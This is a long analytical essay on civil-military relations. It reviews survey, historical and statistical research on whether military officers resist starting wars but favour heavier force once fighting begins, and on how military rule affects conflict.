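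People who rated humanitarian missions as very important may still oppose a particular one when they hear what it would cost. The survey also came after the interventions in Somalia, Haiti and Bosnia, when much of the debate about force concerned the missions officers liked least. The same officers might have sounded more hawkish in 1983, when the main enemy was the Soviet Union.

In 1998 and 1999, 53 percent of the public agreed that high-ranking civilians should have the final say on whether to use force. When Krebs and Ralston put the same statement to 913 Americans in June 2021, 43 percent agreed. Their survey sampled only the public, so it cannot show whether the gap between officers and prominent civilians has also changed.

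### Veterans in office and American disputes, 1816 to 1992

Feaver and Gelpi had no surveys of officers from periods such as 1850, so they used veterans in political office as a substitute when studying earlier wars. In the 1998-99 survey, the answers of prominent civilians who had served fell between those of officers and other civilians, usually closer to the officers'. Their book compares veterans to Colin Powell and nonveterans to Madeleine Albright, who argued for intervention in the Balkans as ambassador to the United Nations and then as secretary of state.

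Gelpi and Feaver (2002), in *Speak softly and carry a big stick?*, tested whether this difference had affected what the country did. They compared the percentage of veterans in the political elite, measured in Congress and the Cabinet, with American militarized interstate disputes from 1816 to 1992. *Choosing Your Battles* considers 111 instances from the same period.

Gelpi and Feaver found that when the percentage of veterans in office was higher, the United States was less likely to initiate disputes but used more force in those it did initiate. They estimated the two effects separately and wrote in 2013 that both were substantial even after they accounted for the usual predictors of conflict. Such studies normally account for the two states' relative power, their distance from each other, and whether they are allies or democracies.

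Veterans held most seats in Congress for much of the Cold War, when the United States had forces around the world and many more occasions to use them than it had in 1850. A simple comparison of the two periods could therefore make veterans look warlike even if they made each decision more cautiously. The estimate of their caution depends on how well the model controls for the growth of American power.

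The result on the level of force has a more basic problem, because a government's caution changes which disputes it enters. Suppose ten crises arise. Four are grave, and any American government would use heavy force in them. Six are minor, and any government that intervened would use only light force. A government with few veterans enters all ten, while a government with many veterans enters the four grave ones and one minor one.

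| Veterans in office | Grave crises entered | Minor crises entered | Share fought with heavy force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Few | 4 | 6 | 40 percent |
| Many | 4 | 1 | 80 percent |

The government with many veterans appears twice as likely to use heavy force only because it stays out of minor disputes. It would have used exactly the same force as the other government in every crisis.

Statistical methods can correct for this kind of selection, but they are most reliable when some factor affects whether a dispute begins without separately affecting how hard the country fights. Such factors are rare in international politics. The enemy's strength and the value of the stakes, for example, affect both.

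The level of force in a dispute is also an imperfect measure of escalation. Datasets of militarized disputes usually grade each state by its most hostile act, on a scale from threats to displays of force, uses of force and war. A government that invades on the first day can receive the same grade as one that drifts into a large war over two years. Even if veterans do cause the United States to use more force, they may do so by choosing a larger operation at the start rather than by escalating later.

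### Can veterans stand in for officers?

Most veterans were never career officers. Many were draftees or volunteers who served for a few years at low rank. Generals have spent decades in the military, and their superiors have repeatedly selected them for promotion. The survey suggests the two groups thought alike in the late 1990s, but there is no comparable evidence for veterans of the War of 1812 or the Civil War.

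It is also unclear how veterans in Congress would affect a president's decision to threaten another state. They might speak against the threat or make clear that they would not fund it. Alternatively, the percentage of veterans in office may just reflect how common military experience was among the president's advisers.

The makeup of the elite also changes with the era, as do many other things that affect war. *Vets Storm American Governance* (Candler 2016) quotes figures from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, showing that veterans made up 72 percent of the House and 78 percent of the Senate in 1971. By 1991 they were slightly more than half of Congress, and by 2016 they held 18 percent of House seats and 20 percent of Senate seats. These shares rise as the generation that fought a large war enters politics and fall as it retires. Only a few such waves have occurred since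 1816, so the 177 years of data contain much less independent evidence than their length implies.

A large war can also make the whole country reluctant to fight again. If that reluctance lasts while the war's veterans are entering Congress, researchers may attribute to the veterans a caution that most voters share. The number of veterans in Congress peaks long after the war, which helps to separate their influence from the public's reluctance. The 1971 figures date from 26 years after the Second World War ended, by which time the country had fought in Korea and Vietnam.

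The effect of military service is also easy to confuse with the effect of political party if one party has more veterans than the other in a given period. Jost, Kertzer and colleagues (2022), in *Advisers and Aggregation in Foreign Policy Decision-Making*, treat party as an important predictor of a policymaker's hawkishness, but they had to adjust for the parties' changing positions. Democrats moved from more hawkish to more dovish during the Cold War, and Republicans did the opposite.

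Individual politicians often fail to fit the pattern, as Feaver and Gelpi acknowledge. In 2013 Senator John McCain, a veteran, wanted military action in Syria, while President Obama, who had never served, was reluctant. Their article defended Chuck Hagel, a Vietnam veteran and Obama's nominee for defense secretary, by arguing that his doubts about intervention were typical of veterans. But Hagel had initially supported the invasion of Iraq and then opposed the surge, the opposite of what the theory predicts in both cases. Feaver and Gelpi suggest that his regret over the war mattered more to him than any general view about how much force to use.

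The data end in 1992, just as the percentage of veterans was falling quickly. Feaver and Gelpi predicted that if it kept falling, the United States would take part in many more interventions like those in Haiti and Kosovo. It is hard to say whether they were right. The United States intervened in Libya in 2011 but held back from striking the Syrian government in 2013, and the attacks of September 11 gave it reasons to fight that were unrelated to how many veterans sat in Congress.

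All of this evidence comes from the United States, which has an unusually powerful military and has never had a successful coup. Cross-national studies have produced mixed findings, according to *Civil-Military Relations and Heterogeneity in Foreign Military Force* (2026). Sechser suggests that civilian oversight makes militaries cautious. If he is right, the American result would apply only to countries with strong civilian control.

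### Surveys in which the military looks more hawkish

Other surveys contradict the view that officers are more reluctant than civilians to use force. Jost, Meshkin and Schub (2022) found in *The Character and Origins of Military Attitudes on the Use of Force* that officers were more hawkish than civilians.

Part of the disagreement may come from what researchers count as hawkish. In their study of advisers, Jost and colleagues measure hawkishness by averaging answers to 15 questions from surveys of American foreign policy elites during the Cold War. Some questions are about whether to use force to contain communism and whether to put offensive military action ahead of diplomacy, while another is about whether the American effort in Vietnam was too limited. An officer who had opposed entering Vietnam but thought the United States should have fought harder once it was there would receive a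 hawkish score on that question. A high average could therefore reflect eagerness to start wars, a preference for heavy force, or both.

The kind of mission matters too. Officers who rank containing a rival power above delivering humanitarian aid will look hawkish in a survey about communism and cautious in a survey about Somalia. Such a ranking would reconcile much of the Cold War evidence with the answers from 1998 and 1999, but it would mean that officers are cautious only about some kinds of mission.

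Studies also differ in which civilians they compare with soldiers. *Is There a Public–Military Gap in the United States?* (Zwald and Berejikian 2022) compared 470 active-duty officers with a representative sample of the public on the proper role of military force, American engagement abroad, and the causes and costs of future wars. It confirmed parts of Huntington's contrast between a liberal society and a conservative military, but also found important differences that do not fit it. Comparisons with the public are useful for testing Huntington's theory, but less useful for predicting what would happen if a president listened to civilian advisers instead of generals, since those advisers are not typical citizens.

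The effect of military service may also depend on what people experienced. *The more combat experiences that veterans endure, the less hawkish* (Dolan, 2020) describes a survey by the political scientist Travis Endicott of 200 veterans, most of them former enlisted personnel, and 999 civilians. The veterans were more hawkish overall. Endicott also asked them whether they had experienced five wartime events, such as exchanging fire or seeing a fellow service member die, and whether they regretted anything they had taken part in. Veterans who reported both more combat and more regret were less supportive of using force.

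That result fits the old idea that experience of war makes soldiers cautious, but the sample was small. Only 21 percent of the veterans, about 42 people, had experienced all five events, and only some of them can have had strong regrets. It is also unclear whether regret turns veterans against the use of force, or whether veterans who have come to oppose it for other reasons look back on their service with more regret.

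In *Military Political Influence*, Spolizino (2021) surveyed 471 Army officers and cadets and found that people who choose to become officers are more hawkish at first, but that service then moderates their willingness to use force. This could explain why some surveys find a hawkish military although senior officers often advise caution. A survey with many cadets and lieutenants would measure people's views before service had changed them, while the generals who advise presidents have served for thirty years.

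However, a single survey cannot track the same people through their careers. If senior officers are less hawkish than cadets, service may have changed their minds, the most hawkish officers may have left early, or the older officers may belong to a generation that was more moderate from the start. The reason matters little to a president who wants to know what current generals are likely to advise, but it matters more for predicting what the cadets will advise when they become generals.

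### Veterans in Congress after 2001

*Out of the Service, Into the House* examines roll call votes in the House of Representatives on the long wars in Afghanistan and Iraq. Members who had served in the military were significantly more likely to vote for closer congressional oversight of operations, including better access to information and limits on troop deployments. Further tests indicated that party did not explain the difference.

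These votes to limit troop deployments during a war are evidence against the idea that military experience makes politicians want more force once fighting has begun. But the index is an imperfect measure of views on escalation because it also included demands for information. A veteran could want Congress to know more about a war and still want to win it with a larger force.

Tier (2021) studied House votes and bills from 2013 to 2019 and found that veterans behaved slightly differently from other members on military issues. In the same dissertation, Tier examined 44 American decisions about the use of force, from the Berlin airlift of 1948 to the campaign against the Islamic State, and found that operations were no more likely to turn out well when the military's preferences prevailed than when civilians asserted theirs. Feaver and Gelpi had said that their analysis could not show which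 side was right. If Tier's result holds, officers' greater knowledge of war does not by itself make their preferences a better guide to using force.

In *Military Experience and Casualty Sensitivity in Elite Discourse* (Journal of Conflict Resolution, 2025), the political scientist Michael Kenwick used a computer to analyze 36,456 congressional speeches that mentioned Iraq or Afghanistan between 2001 and 2014. Members of Congress who had never served in the military spoke more negatively about the wars after people from the communities they represented became casualties. There was no evidence that veterans in Congress did the same.

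Kenwick explains this by treating veterans as experts, whose knowledge and standing make them slower to change their views when casualties rise. Veterans may also have had less to fear from voters, who could hardly accuse them of not understanding the harm war does. In either case, being slow to change their views is different from wanting to escalate. As casualties rose in the Iraq War, a veteran would tend to keep the same position, whether that was support or opposition.

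The study also found no evidence that veterans were more hawkish or dovish in overall tone than other members. This is a problem for the theory, because veterans who wanted to fight these wars harder might be expected to speak of them more favorably. But tone is a crude guide to what a speaker wants. A senator who complained that the president had sent too few troops to Iraq would have sounded negative about the war while asking for escalation.

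In *Choosing Your Battles*, Feaver and Gelpi also called it a myth that the American public is especially averse to casualties, and argued that people turn against wars they think the country is losing. Bacevich disagreed, noting that support for the mission in Somalia fell from 43 percent in September 1993 to 36 percent after eighteen American soldiers died in Mogadishu the following month. Support had already been falling, so those polls cannot settle the matter. But members of Congress who had never served responded to local casualties in Iraq and Afghanistan, which suggests that many politicians expect voters to care about casualties.

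### Heavier force has more support than slower starts

There is better evidence that serving officers want to use more force than civilians do once the country has decided to fight than that they are slower to start wars. Betts found this preference for more force in officers' advice on real decisions, and Feaver and Gelpi found it in survey answers that could not affect any decision. The strongest contrary evidence comes from politicians who once served, but voters and parties influence them as well as their military experience.

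Most of this evidence, however, concerns the size of an operation. Much less evidence exists on whether officers are more eager than civilians to send reinforcements when a limited war goes badly, and the ten escalation decisions Betts studied remain the most direct test.

The claim that officers are slower to start wars depends more on the kind of war than the claim that they are quicker to escalate does. It holds up well for humanitarian missions and others without an obvious connection to American security, such as sending troops to stop a civil war in a distant country. It is doubtful for conflicts with a major rival, where officers have sometimes been bolder than the president, as they were during the Cuban missile crisis. A president can expect generals to want a larger force in both cases, but should not count on them to hesitate when the opponent is a major rival.

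## Why would the same officers resist a war and then ask for more force?

An officer who argues against a war in March and asks for another 50,000 troops in September may want the same things in both months. Once troops are fighting, staying out is no longer possible, and an officer who disliked every way of going to war must still choose among the ways of continuing it.

### The same preferences before and during a war

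Suppose a president can send a small force, send a large force or do nothing. Civilians and officers agree that the small force has a 30 percent chance of success and the large one 80 percent. Civilians value success at 100. They subtract 10 for sending the small force and 65 for sending the large one, which might require calling up reserves and asking Congress for money. Officers value success at only 40, because the political goal matters less to them, and subtract 5 for the small force and 25 for the large one. They also subtract 40 if the mission fails.

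Civilians therefore score the small force at 0.3 × 100 − 10 = 20. Officers score it at 0.3 × 40 − 0.7 × 40 − 5 = −21.

| Choice | Civilians | Officers before the war | Officers once troops are committed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 | Not available |
| Small force | 20 | −21 | −21 |
| Large force | 15 | −1 | −1 |
| Withdraw | | | −40 |

Before the war, officers advise doing nothing and civilians prefer the small force. If the president sends the small force anyway, withdrawal would count as a failure, so officers now rank the large force first. Civilians still prefer the small force and may wonder why officers who opposed the war want to expand it.

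Officers give both pieces of advice because they lose so much when a war fails. If they lost nothing, they would score both forces at 7, support the war and be indifferent to its size. Any loss from failure makes them prefer the large force to the small one, and a loss greater than 35 makes them prefer no war. At a loss of 40 they are nearly indifferent between a large war and none, so slightly better odds of success would lead them to support it. This is consistent with *Military Influence And the Post-Vietnam Use of Force* (1989), a study of American decisions since 1973, which found that senior officers were neither the most warlike of the president's advisers nor doves.

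The example assumes that the president cannot rescue a failed small force by reinforcing it. If reinforcements would still have an 80 percent chance of success, officers would score starting small at about 6 and support it. They have reason to object only if delay makes success less likely. If delay lowers the chance to 40 percent, officers score starting small at about −16. If the small force then fails, they score reinforcement at −33 and withdrawal at −40, so they still ask for more troops. Civilians score reinforcement at −25 and would rather leave, as long as they don't count withdrawal itself as a loss.

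In *Lessons of History and Lessons of Vietnam* (1986), David Petraeus, then an Army major and later the commander in Iraq, wrote that Vietnam had reminded American officers how soon the public tires of a long war. They concluded that the first force sent should be large enough to win before support ran out.

### Blame for failure

Petraeus also describes a grievance that could make failure worse for officers than for civilians. Officers came out of Vietnam believing that civilian leaders had not understood military operations and had lacked the will to finish the war, while soldiers carried the heaviest burden. William Knowlton, a retired general, told the Army War College class of 1985: "Those who ordered the meal were not there when the waiter brought the check."

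If fear of blame is the cause, officers should pay more attention to the chance of failure than to the value of the goal. They should resist less when a civilian publicly accepts responsibility for the risk. In that case they should also press less for reinforcements, because they would be blamed less for a withdrawal.

It is hard to observe whether officers oppose a war to protect their reputations. Few generals would admit this to a president, and an officer who fears losing soldiers for nothing would give much the same advice as one who fears for a promotion.

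### The lessons of Korea and Vietnam

American officers were giving all-or-nothing advice well before Vietnam. In *Korea, the Never-Again Club, and Indochina*, Petraeus (1987) connects this advice to their frustration in the Korean War, when American pilots could bomb only the southern half of the bridges over the Yalu River and could not chase enemy planes into Manchuria. Journalists gave the name "Never-Again Club" to the Army generals who came home opposed to another limited land war in Asia.

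Officers took this position for different reasons. The officers Betts calls absolutists thought limits on force were foolish. Those he calls pragmatists accepted limits but worried that President Eisenhower had cut conventional forces so far that a war in Asia would use up the troops needed in Europe.

Both groups influenced the advice on Indochina in 1954. The Army estimated that victory would take seven to twelve divisions. It could send two within 30 days and five more over the next 120, but only by weakening its commitment to NATO. An admiral in the defense secretary's office warned against a partial intervention with air and naval units: "One cannot go over Niagara Falls in a barrel slightly."

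Yet Petraeus concludes that most of the chiefs objected only to a limited intervention. In May 1954 their formal advice emphasized attacking China, which supplied the Vietnamese communists, and using atomic weapons if that seemed militarily advantageous. So officers who resisted a few air strikes were prepared to consider a much larger war.

Vietnam made this outlook more common. By the 1980s, in Petraeus's summary, officers thought that the United States should "either bite the bullet or duck, but not nibble". Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger, a civilian, turned similar ideas into what became known as the Weinberger Doctrine. Weinberger (1984), in *The Uses of Military Power*, set six tests for sending troops into combat:

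1. The fight must be vital to the interests of the United States or its allies.
2. The country must commit enough force to win, or none.
3. It must have clear political and military objectives.
4. It must keep reassessing whether its forces suit those objectives.
5. It must have reasonable assurance of support from the public and Congress.
6. Combat must be a last resort.

According to Milestone Documents' *Colin Powell*, the Powell Doctrine drew largely on Weinberger's principles, though Powell did not use that name. In *U.S. Forces* (1992), Powell asked similar questions about objectives, costs and risks but rejected any fixed set of rules. He distrusted experts who recommend "a little surgical bombing", because when it fails, other experts ask for a little more. An officer who expects this escalation has a reason to resist even a limited operation.

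However, neither man recommended escalating whenever a war went badly. Weinberger wanted the United States to keep asking whether a war served the national interest and to stop fighting if it did not. He defended President Reagan's withdrawal from Lebanon, where troops equipped only for peacekeeping had come under attack. Powell likewise defended the decision not to advance on Baghdad in 1991, because capturing Saddam Hussein would not have justified the casualties and a long occupation. An officer who followed either doctrine might recommend withdrawing from a failing war.

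The doctrines also cannot have started the pattern, because officers gave all-or-nothing advice thirty years before Weinberger's speech. They may have made such advice more respectable and given officers a vocabulary for it. If the experience of frustrating limited wars causes the pattern, it should be strongest among officers who fought in one and weaken as those officers retire. Petraeus himself warned against applying the lessons of Vietnam mechanically, partly because doing so requires leaders to know in advance how a war will go and whether the public will support it.

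### Distaste for limited missions

In the early 1990s, Les Aspin, chairman of the House Armed Services Committee, said officers had formed an "All-or-Nothing" school, which he contrasted with a "Limited Objectives" school, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Tinkering With Deadly Force*.

Recchia's *Soldiers, Civilians, and Multilateral Humanitarian Intervention* (2015) describes a similar attitude to humanitarian missions. Before agreeing to one, American generals typically ask for clear objectives, a way out and help from allies. If civilians order them in anyway, they want overwhelming force and as much autonomy as possible. An example of their reluctance came in 1998, when the chairman and vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs warned that the United States might "get stuck" in an open-ended mission in Kosovo (*The Legacy of Srebrenica, America's Generals, and Multilateral Humanitarian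 Intervention*, War on the Rocks).

Help from allies matters because much of the cost comes after the fighting. The United Nations resolution that authorized the 1994 intervention in Haiti also promised a peacekeeping force. About six months after the intervention, the United States handed over to 6,000 peacekeepers, most of them from other countries. If such a promise lowered the officers' cost for the large force in the example from 25 to 20, they would score that force at 4 and support the mission.

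Distaste for a mission explains officers' caution better than it explains their requests for more force. An officer who thinks policing a foreign city is not a soldier's job should want to leave, unless leaving would look like defeat.

### Combat, confidence and organizational interest

Even if combat experience makes officers cautious, that alone would not make them want a larger force. If combat experience doubled the costs that officers count in the example, they would score both forces at −26. If it raised those costs further, they would prefer the small force.

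*Tempered by war* (Basha i Novosejt and McNulty, 2023) compares three officials who served in the Second World War and later helped make policy on Vietnam. Roger Hilsman, an assistant secretary of state, had fought behind Japanese lines in Burma. He opposed sending conventional ground troops to Vietnam and using air power offensively, and he did not become more hawkish as the war grew. Walt Rostow, President Johnson's national security adviser, had picked bombing targets from an office in London, and he fervently supported bombing North Vietnam. His colleague Nicholas Katzenbach had spent two years in a German prison camp after his bomber was shot down. Katzenbach said he finally understood that he and Rostow disagreed because Rostow had picked the targets he was sent to bomb.

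Three officials are too few to establish a general rule, and all of them were civilians by then. But Hilsman's case fits the idea that close combat makes people cautious, and counts against the idea that it makes them want to escalate.

Another cause is confidence in a particular military tool. Rostow believed that attacks on oil supplies had helped defeat Germany, and he recommended similar attacks on North Vietnam. Hilsman was similarly confident in small guerrilla units like his own. But George Ball had studied the bombing of Germany after the war and concluded that it had contributed little to the victory. As an undersecretary of state, he opposed bombing North Vietnam.

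Confidence in military force should lead people to support starting wars as well as escalating them. An officer who believed that the small force had an 80 percent chance of success would score it at 19 and recommend it. Confidence explains the observed pattern only if officers trust large forces and distrust small ones.

Organizational interest can lead officers to oppose a war that would drain the military. In his 1987 dissertation, quoted in Bray's *David Petraeus*, Petraeus wrote that fighting insurgencies could cost enough to threaten the well-being of all American forces, including those not involved. A service should be more willing to fight if Congress pays for new units than if the war uses up existing ones. Once the war has begun, its generals have an additional reason to ask for more forces, because the request may also enlarge their service. Organizational interest should therefore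 lead the Army and the Air Force to give different advice about the same war, depending on whose forces and budget it would affect.

### Sunk costs

Sunk costs are losses that no later decision can recover, such as the deaths of soldiers. They can prolong a war if leaders or officers feel that stopping would make those deaths pointless. In the example, the loss of 40 from withdrawal is not a sunk cost, because officers can still avoid it by winning.

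People often combine a wish to avoid future harm with a wish to justify past losses. In July 1965 Ball warned President Johnson that after heavy casualties the United States could not stop short of its full objectives without national humiliation. Humiliation would be a new harm, which leaders may reasonably want to avoid. But if they kept fighting only to justify the casualties, they would be acting on a sunk cost.

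If sunk costs drive escalation, officers and leaders should become more determined as casualties rise, even when the chance of success stays the same. Sunk costs cannot explain why officers resist a war before it begins, unless they expect that losses would later lead their leaders to escalate.

### Gambling for resurrection

Leaders can also have a selfish reason to continue a losing war. *Conflict, Agency, and Gambling for Resurrection* (Downs and Rocke 1994) treats the leader as an agent and the public as the principal. The public knows less than the leader about whether an intervention was wise, so it judges the leader by the result. The threat of removal after a defeat deters reckless leaders from starting wars, but it also gives a losing leader a reason to keep fighting when a well-informed public would stop.

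Suppose ending a war now is worth −20 to the country. Another year of fighting has a 10 percent chance of a victory worth 100 and a 90 percent chance of a defeat worth −60. Fighting on is worth −44 on average, so the country should stop. But a leader who would lose office after either a settlement or a defeat has a 10 percent chance of staying in office by fighting on and no chance by stopping.

Goemans and Fey (2008) show in *Risky but Rational* that leaders may gamble even when the public is fully informed, because supporters cannot commit to keeping a leader who does badly. A leader who needs the support of at least half of 200 people is almost certain to fall if each person has a 40 percent chance of supporting the leader. A gamble equally likely to change that chance to 30 or 50 percent leaves average support the same but gives the leader about a 25 percent chance of survival. A leader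 who starts at 60 percent is almost certain to survive, so should avoid a similar gamble.

Goemans and Fey apply this to Germany in the winter of 1916–17, when its leaders began unrestricted submarine warfare knowing it would probably bring the United States into the war. But the case does not isolate the leader's motive, because the army and navy commands had pressed for the campaign and Chancellor Theobald von Bethmann Hollweg had resisted it before giving way.

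Officers can gamble for similar reasons when a defeat would end their careers, but a request for more troops is not necessarily a gamble. In the original example, the large force is the safer military choice because it raises the chance of success from 30 to 80 percent. Gambling is a more plausible explanation when officers recommend an operation with poor odds because every alternative would certainly fail.

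### How to tell the causes apart

A change of leader or commander can help distinguish concern for office and reputation from sunk costs as reasons to continue a war. The same soldiers have died, but a successor usually gets less of the blame. *Peace at What Price?* uses culpability to explain why voters hold some leaders accountable for a war and not others. Eisenhower, who had not started the Korean War, accepted an armistice in 1953 that included concessions to the communists, and most Americans were relieved. His case fits this explanation, but voters had also elected him partly because they expected him to bring peace.

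Researchers could also privately ask officers to estimate the chance of success when they recommend a level of force. Officers who are confident in force should give it a higher chance of success than civilians do, while those who fear blame might give the same chance as civilians and still recommend a larger force. Retired officers would be a useful comparison because they keep their combat experience and memories of earlier wars but are no longer responsible for the result of a new one.

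Comparing wars would help distinguish between the remaining causes. If distaste for the mission matters most, officers should be cautious about peacekeeping even when success is likely, and bolder about fighting another army when the odds are the same. If sunk costs matter most, officers should give different advice about two wars with equal prospects but different numbers of casualties already suffered. Recommendations alone cannot support most of these comparisons, because officers with different motives often give the same advice.

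### When officers should stop asking for more

The pattern should weaken when reinforcements would do little good. If a munitions shortage lowered the large force's chance of success from 80 to 50 percent, officers would score the large force at −25 and the small force at −21, so they would prefer to continue with the small force. Munitions were a concern again in 2026, and shortages may also make officers more cautious about starting a war, particularly if the war would use weapons they are saving for a more dangerous enemy.

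Officers should also support a small operation when it is enough to achieve a limited goal. Powell accepted the 1986 air strikes on Libya, which had an objective short of victory. If civilians make clear that withdrawal will not count as a defeat, the officers in the example would score it at 0 and prefer it to using the large force.

These preferences change if the leader will bear the blame instead of the officers. A president who would lose 40 from failure would score the large force at 7, doing nothing at 0 and the small force at −8. Officers who expected no blame would score both forces at 7. They would support the war and not care how large the force was, while the president would insist on the larger one.

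## Does military caution survive without civilian control?

American officers advise civilians, who can end the officers' careers if a war goes badly. If this threat makes officers cautious, those whom no civilian can punish should be more willing to use force. The United States has had no such officers, so researchers have studied countries where soldiers govern or share power with civilians.

### States under military rule

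Sechser's *Are Soldiers Less War-Prone Than Statesmen?* was the first quantitative test of the claim that officers are more cautious than civilian leaders about using force. Combat experience and fear of civilian punishment could each explain why American officers are cautious. If combat experience is the reason, states under military rule should start fewer conflicts than other states, but if fear of punishment is the reason, they should start more.

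Sechser found that they start more. The difference was statistically significant, which counts against the idea that soldiers are cautious wherever they serve.

But officers who run a government are unusual. Many seized power, and Huntington would not have called them professionals, since he defined a professional officer corps partly by its obedience to civilians. He could have accepted Sechser's result and still held that professional officers are cautious.

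States under military rule also tend to lack competitive elections, independent legislatures and a free press, any of which could restrain a leader regardless of what the officers wanted. Researchers who ignored democracy might attribute to civilian control restraint that voters impose. In a study of 120 countries, Choi and James (2008) therefore examine civilian or military control, how a country recruits its soldiers, diplomatic contacts and open media, as well as democracy.

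### Leaders who served and leaders who fought

Horowitz and Stam (2014), in *How Prior Military Experience Influences the Future Militarized Behavior of Leaders*, studied rulers instead of regimes, using the backgrounds of more than 2,500 heads of state from 1875 to 2004. The leaders most likely to start militarized disputes and wars were former rebels and those who had served in the military without seeing combat. Horowitz and Stam argue that leaders in the second group, such as Kaiser Wilhelm II and George W. Bush, were familiar enough with the military to want to use it but had not learned in combat what can go wrong. Former rebels are probably willing to take large risks, since rebellions usually fail and often ruin those who join them.

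In a 2012 draft of the article, Horowitz and Stam also reported that leaders with combat experience were significantly more likely than others to threaten or use force in countries that were extremely autocratic or had weak civilian control of the military, but no more likely elsewhere. This suggests that combat does not by itself make people cautious.

Some research suggests that combat makes people less cautious. In a survey of retired American officers, those who had seen combat were less sensitive to risk than those who had not. In Burundi, people from villages that had experienced fighting were more willing to take risks. If combat makes even American officers more willing to take risks, their caution about war must come from something else, such as civilian oversight. But an officer with a general tolerance for risk would not necessarily recommend invading another country.

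Heads of state also differ from generals in having no civilian superior who can dismiss them. Horowitz and Stam think that some autocracies, such as Iraq before Saddam Hussein, reward people who are unusually willing to use violence. A combat veteran who rules such a country has won power over violent rivals, while one who leads a democracy may be a former conscript who won an election. Weak civilian control may therefore affect which veterans reach power rather than how a given veteran behaves in office.

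A related problem is that countries in dangerous neighborhoods may prefer soldiers as leaders, so danger could explain both why a soldier is in office and why the country has disputes. Horowitz and Stam controlled for this danger, adjusted for how likely each leader was to have a military background, and looked separately at leaders who had entered office in the most nearly random way. Their results held. These checks help to rule out danger as the explanation, but they are less useful for showing what kind of soldier became leader.

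### Why might military rulers fight more?

Comparing military governments only with other autocracies removes much of the effect of democracy. *Are Military Regimes Really Belligerent?* (Kim 2016) reviews three studies that do this. All three found military rulers more prone to conflict than at least some civilian dictators, but they gave different explanations.

Lai and Slater (2006) argue that military governments lack the party organizations that help civilian dictators stay in power, so their leaders are less secure and start disputes to rally support at home. In their account, the leaders' military backgrounds play no part in this.

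Weeks (2012) argues that military training matters because it teaches officers to see threats and to regard force as necessary and effective. In a junta, a group of officers rules together, so the leader answers to people who share his readiness to use force, whereas the leader of a party-based dictatorship answers to party officials who may remove him after a failed war. Weeks ranks juntas as more belligerent than party-based dictatorships but less belligerent than one-man dictatorships.

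Debs and Goemans (2010) argue that military dictators cling to office and are less willing to make concessions abroad because they are more likely than civilian dictators to end up in prison or dead if they lose power. They found that military rulers took part in more wars, but did not claim that these rulers started more.

Of these explanations, only Weeks's depends on officers wanting to use force. Debs and Goemans's account also complicates the idea that punishment makes soldiers cautious, because it holds that military rulers expect harsher punishment than civilian rulers do. The effect depends on what the punishment is for. If a civilian fires generals after a botched invasion, other generals have a reason to avoid doubtful invasions. But a ruler whom rival officers would shoot after a coup has reason to reject any settlement that might provoke a coup.

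Weak civilian control can lead to war even when officers do not want one. Jonathan Powell's *Regime Vulnerability and the Diversionary Threat of Force* (2014) found that governments at greater risk of a coup start disputes to divert attention from problems at home, though less so when they have taken other strong measures to prevent coups. A leader who fears the army may start a conflict that a researcher could mistake for evidence that the army was eager to fight.

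General Leopoldo Galtieri took over Argentina's junta in December 1981, and less than four months later Argentina invaded the Falkland Islands, a British territory. To find out whether such haste was typical, Siverson and Johnson (2016), in *Trigger-happy?*, measured how many days after taking office leaders started their first dispute, for leaders who took office between 1946 and 1999. In their data, 509 leaders started at least one dispute, and 329 started at least one that involved the use of force.

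They classified the leaders in three ways, following Lai and Slater, Weeks, and Debs and Goemans. Military rulers started disputes unusually early under all three, and military strongmen were the quickest. Lai and Slater's juntas were the only military category without a significant effect, perhaps because a group of officers needs time to agree.

Siverson and Johnson reason that rulers who wanted a diversion or feared for their lives would first spend time securing their position. Early disputes would therefore fit Weeks's explanation better than the others. But a general may be least secure just after seizing power, and so have the most to gain from a popular conflict then.

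These studies also differ in which governments they count as military. For the years they both cover, Weeks classifies 105 leaders as heads of juntas and Lai and Slater classify 50, but only 16 leaders are on both lists. Combining juntas and military strongmen gives 165 leaders for Weeks and 185 for Lai and Slater, with 121 in common. Findings about military rule in general are therefore more reliable than findings about juntas.

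### Officers who share power with civilians

Many governments fall somewhere between firm civilian control and military rule. White (2021), in *Generals in the Cabinet*, counted the positions that officers held in cabinets and state councils in different countries and compared the counts with those countries' records of starting conflicts. He considered three possibilities: officers in government might favor force, they might oppose it because they know the harm it does, or sharing power might itself lead to conflict by making officers and civilians deliberate badly about national security. He found the strongest support for the third.

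If he is right, a government in which officers and civilians compete could be more prone to conflict than one that either side firmly controls, so the risk would not rise steadily with officers' influence. Comparing only military and civilian governments would not show this.

Divided power could also make it harder to avoid war by bargaining. Fearon includes the inability to commit to a deal among the causes of war, and a neighbor has little reason to accept a treaty from a civilian leader whose generals may ignore it. The dissertation *Civil-Military Relations and Conflict Dynamics* argues that weak civilian control raises the risk of conflict, and criticizes bargaining models for treating each state as a single actor.

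### Threatened borders and the selection problem

Researchers cannot assign military rule to countries at random, so in all of these comparisons the countries that soldiers govern may have been more likely to fight under civilian rule too.

Kim thinks disputed borders explain both military rule and conflict. A country whose neighbor claims part of its land builds a large army and gives its officers more money and autonomy. Its leaders could guard against a coup by promoting officers for loyalty or dividing the forces into rival units, but they hesitate because this would weaken the army against the neighbor. The army then has the means to take power. The country is also more likely to fight, because territorial disputes turn violent more often than other disputes.

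Suppose that any government, whether a junta or a party-based dictatorship, has a 30 percent chance of starting a dispute in a year when its territory is under threat and a 5 percent chance in other years. Suppose also that juntas govern mostly in threatened countries.

| Government | Years under threat | Years without threat | Disputes started |
|---|---|---|---|
| Junta, 100 years in all | 80 | 20 | 25 |
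| Party-based dictatorship, 100 years in all | 20 | 80 | 10 |

The juntas start two and a half times as many disputes as party-based dictatorships, but a party-based dictatorship in the same position would have started just as many. A comparison of only the years under threat would show no difference in how often the two kinds of regime start disputes.

Kim found much the same pattern in data from 1946 to 2000. Juntas were two to three times as likely to emerge in countries with a territorial rival as in countries with no rival. Rivalries over other issues had no such effect, and territorial rivalries did not make other kinds of autocracy more likely. Juntas started more disputes than party-based dictatorships, but the difference disappeared when Kim controlled for territorial rivalry. Even without that control, juntas were unusually aggressive only in disputes over territory.

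Kim checked whether the way initiation was measured explained the missing link between military rule and conflict. Standard data treat the state that makes the first military move as the initiator, but a threatened state may move first because it expects an attack. Kim therefore repeated the analysis treating the state that wanted to change the existing situation by force as the initiator, and again using serious international crises instead of militarized disputes. Neither change restored the link. When Kim allowed for lasting differences between pairs of states, civilian dictatorships appeared more prone to conflict than military ones.

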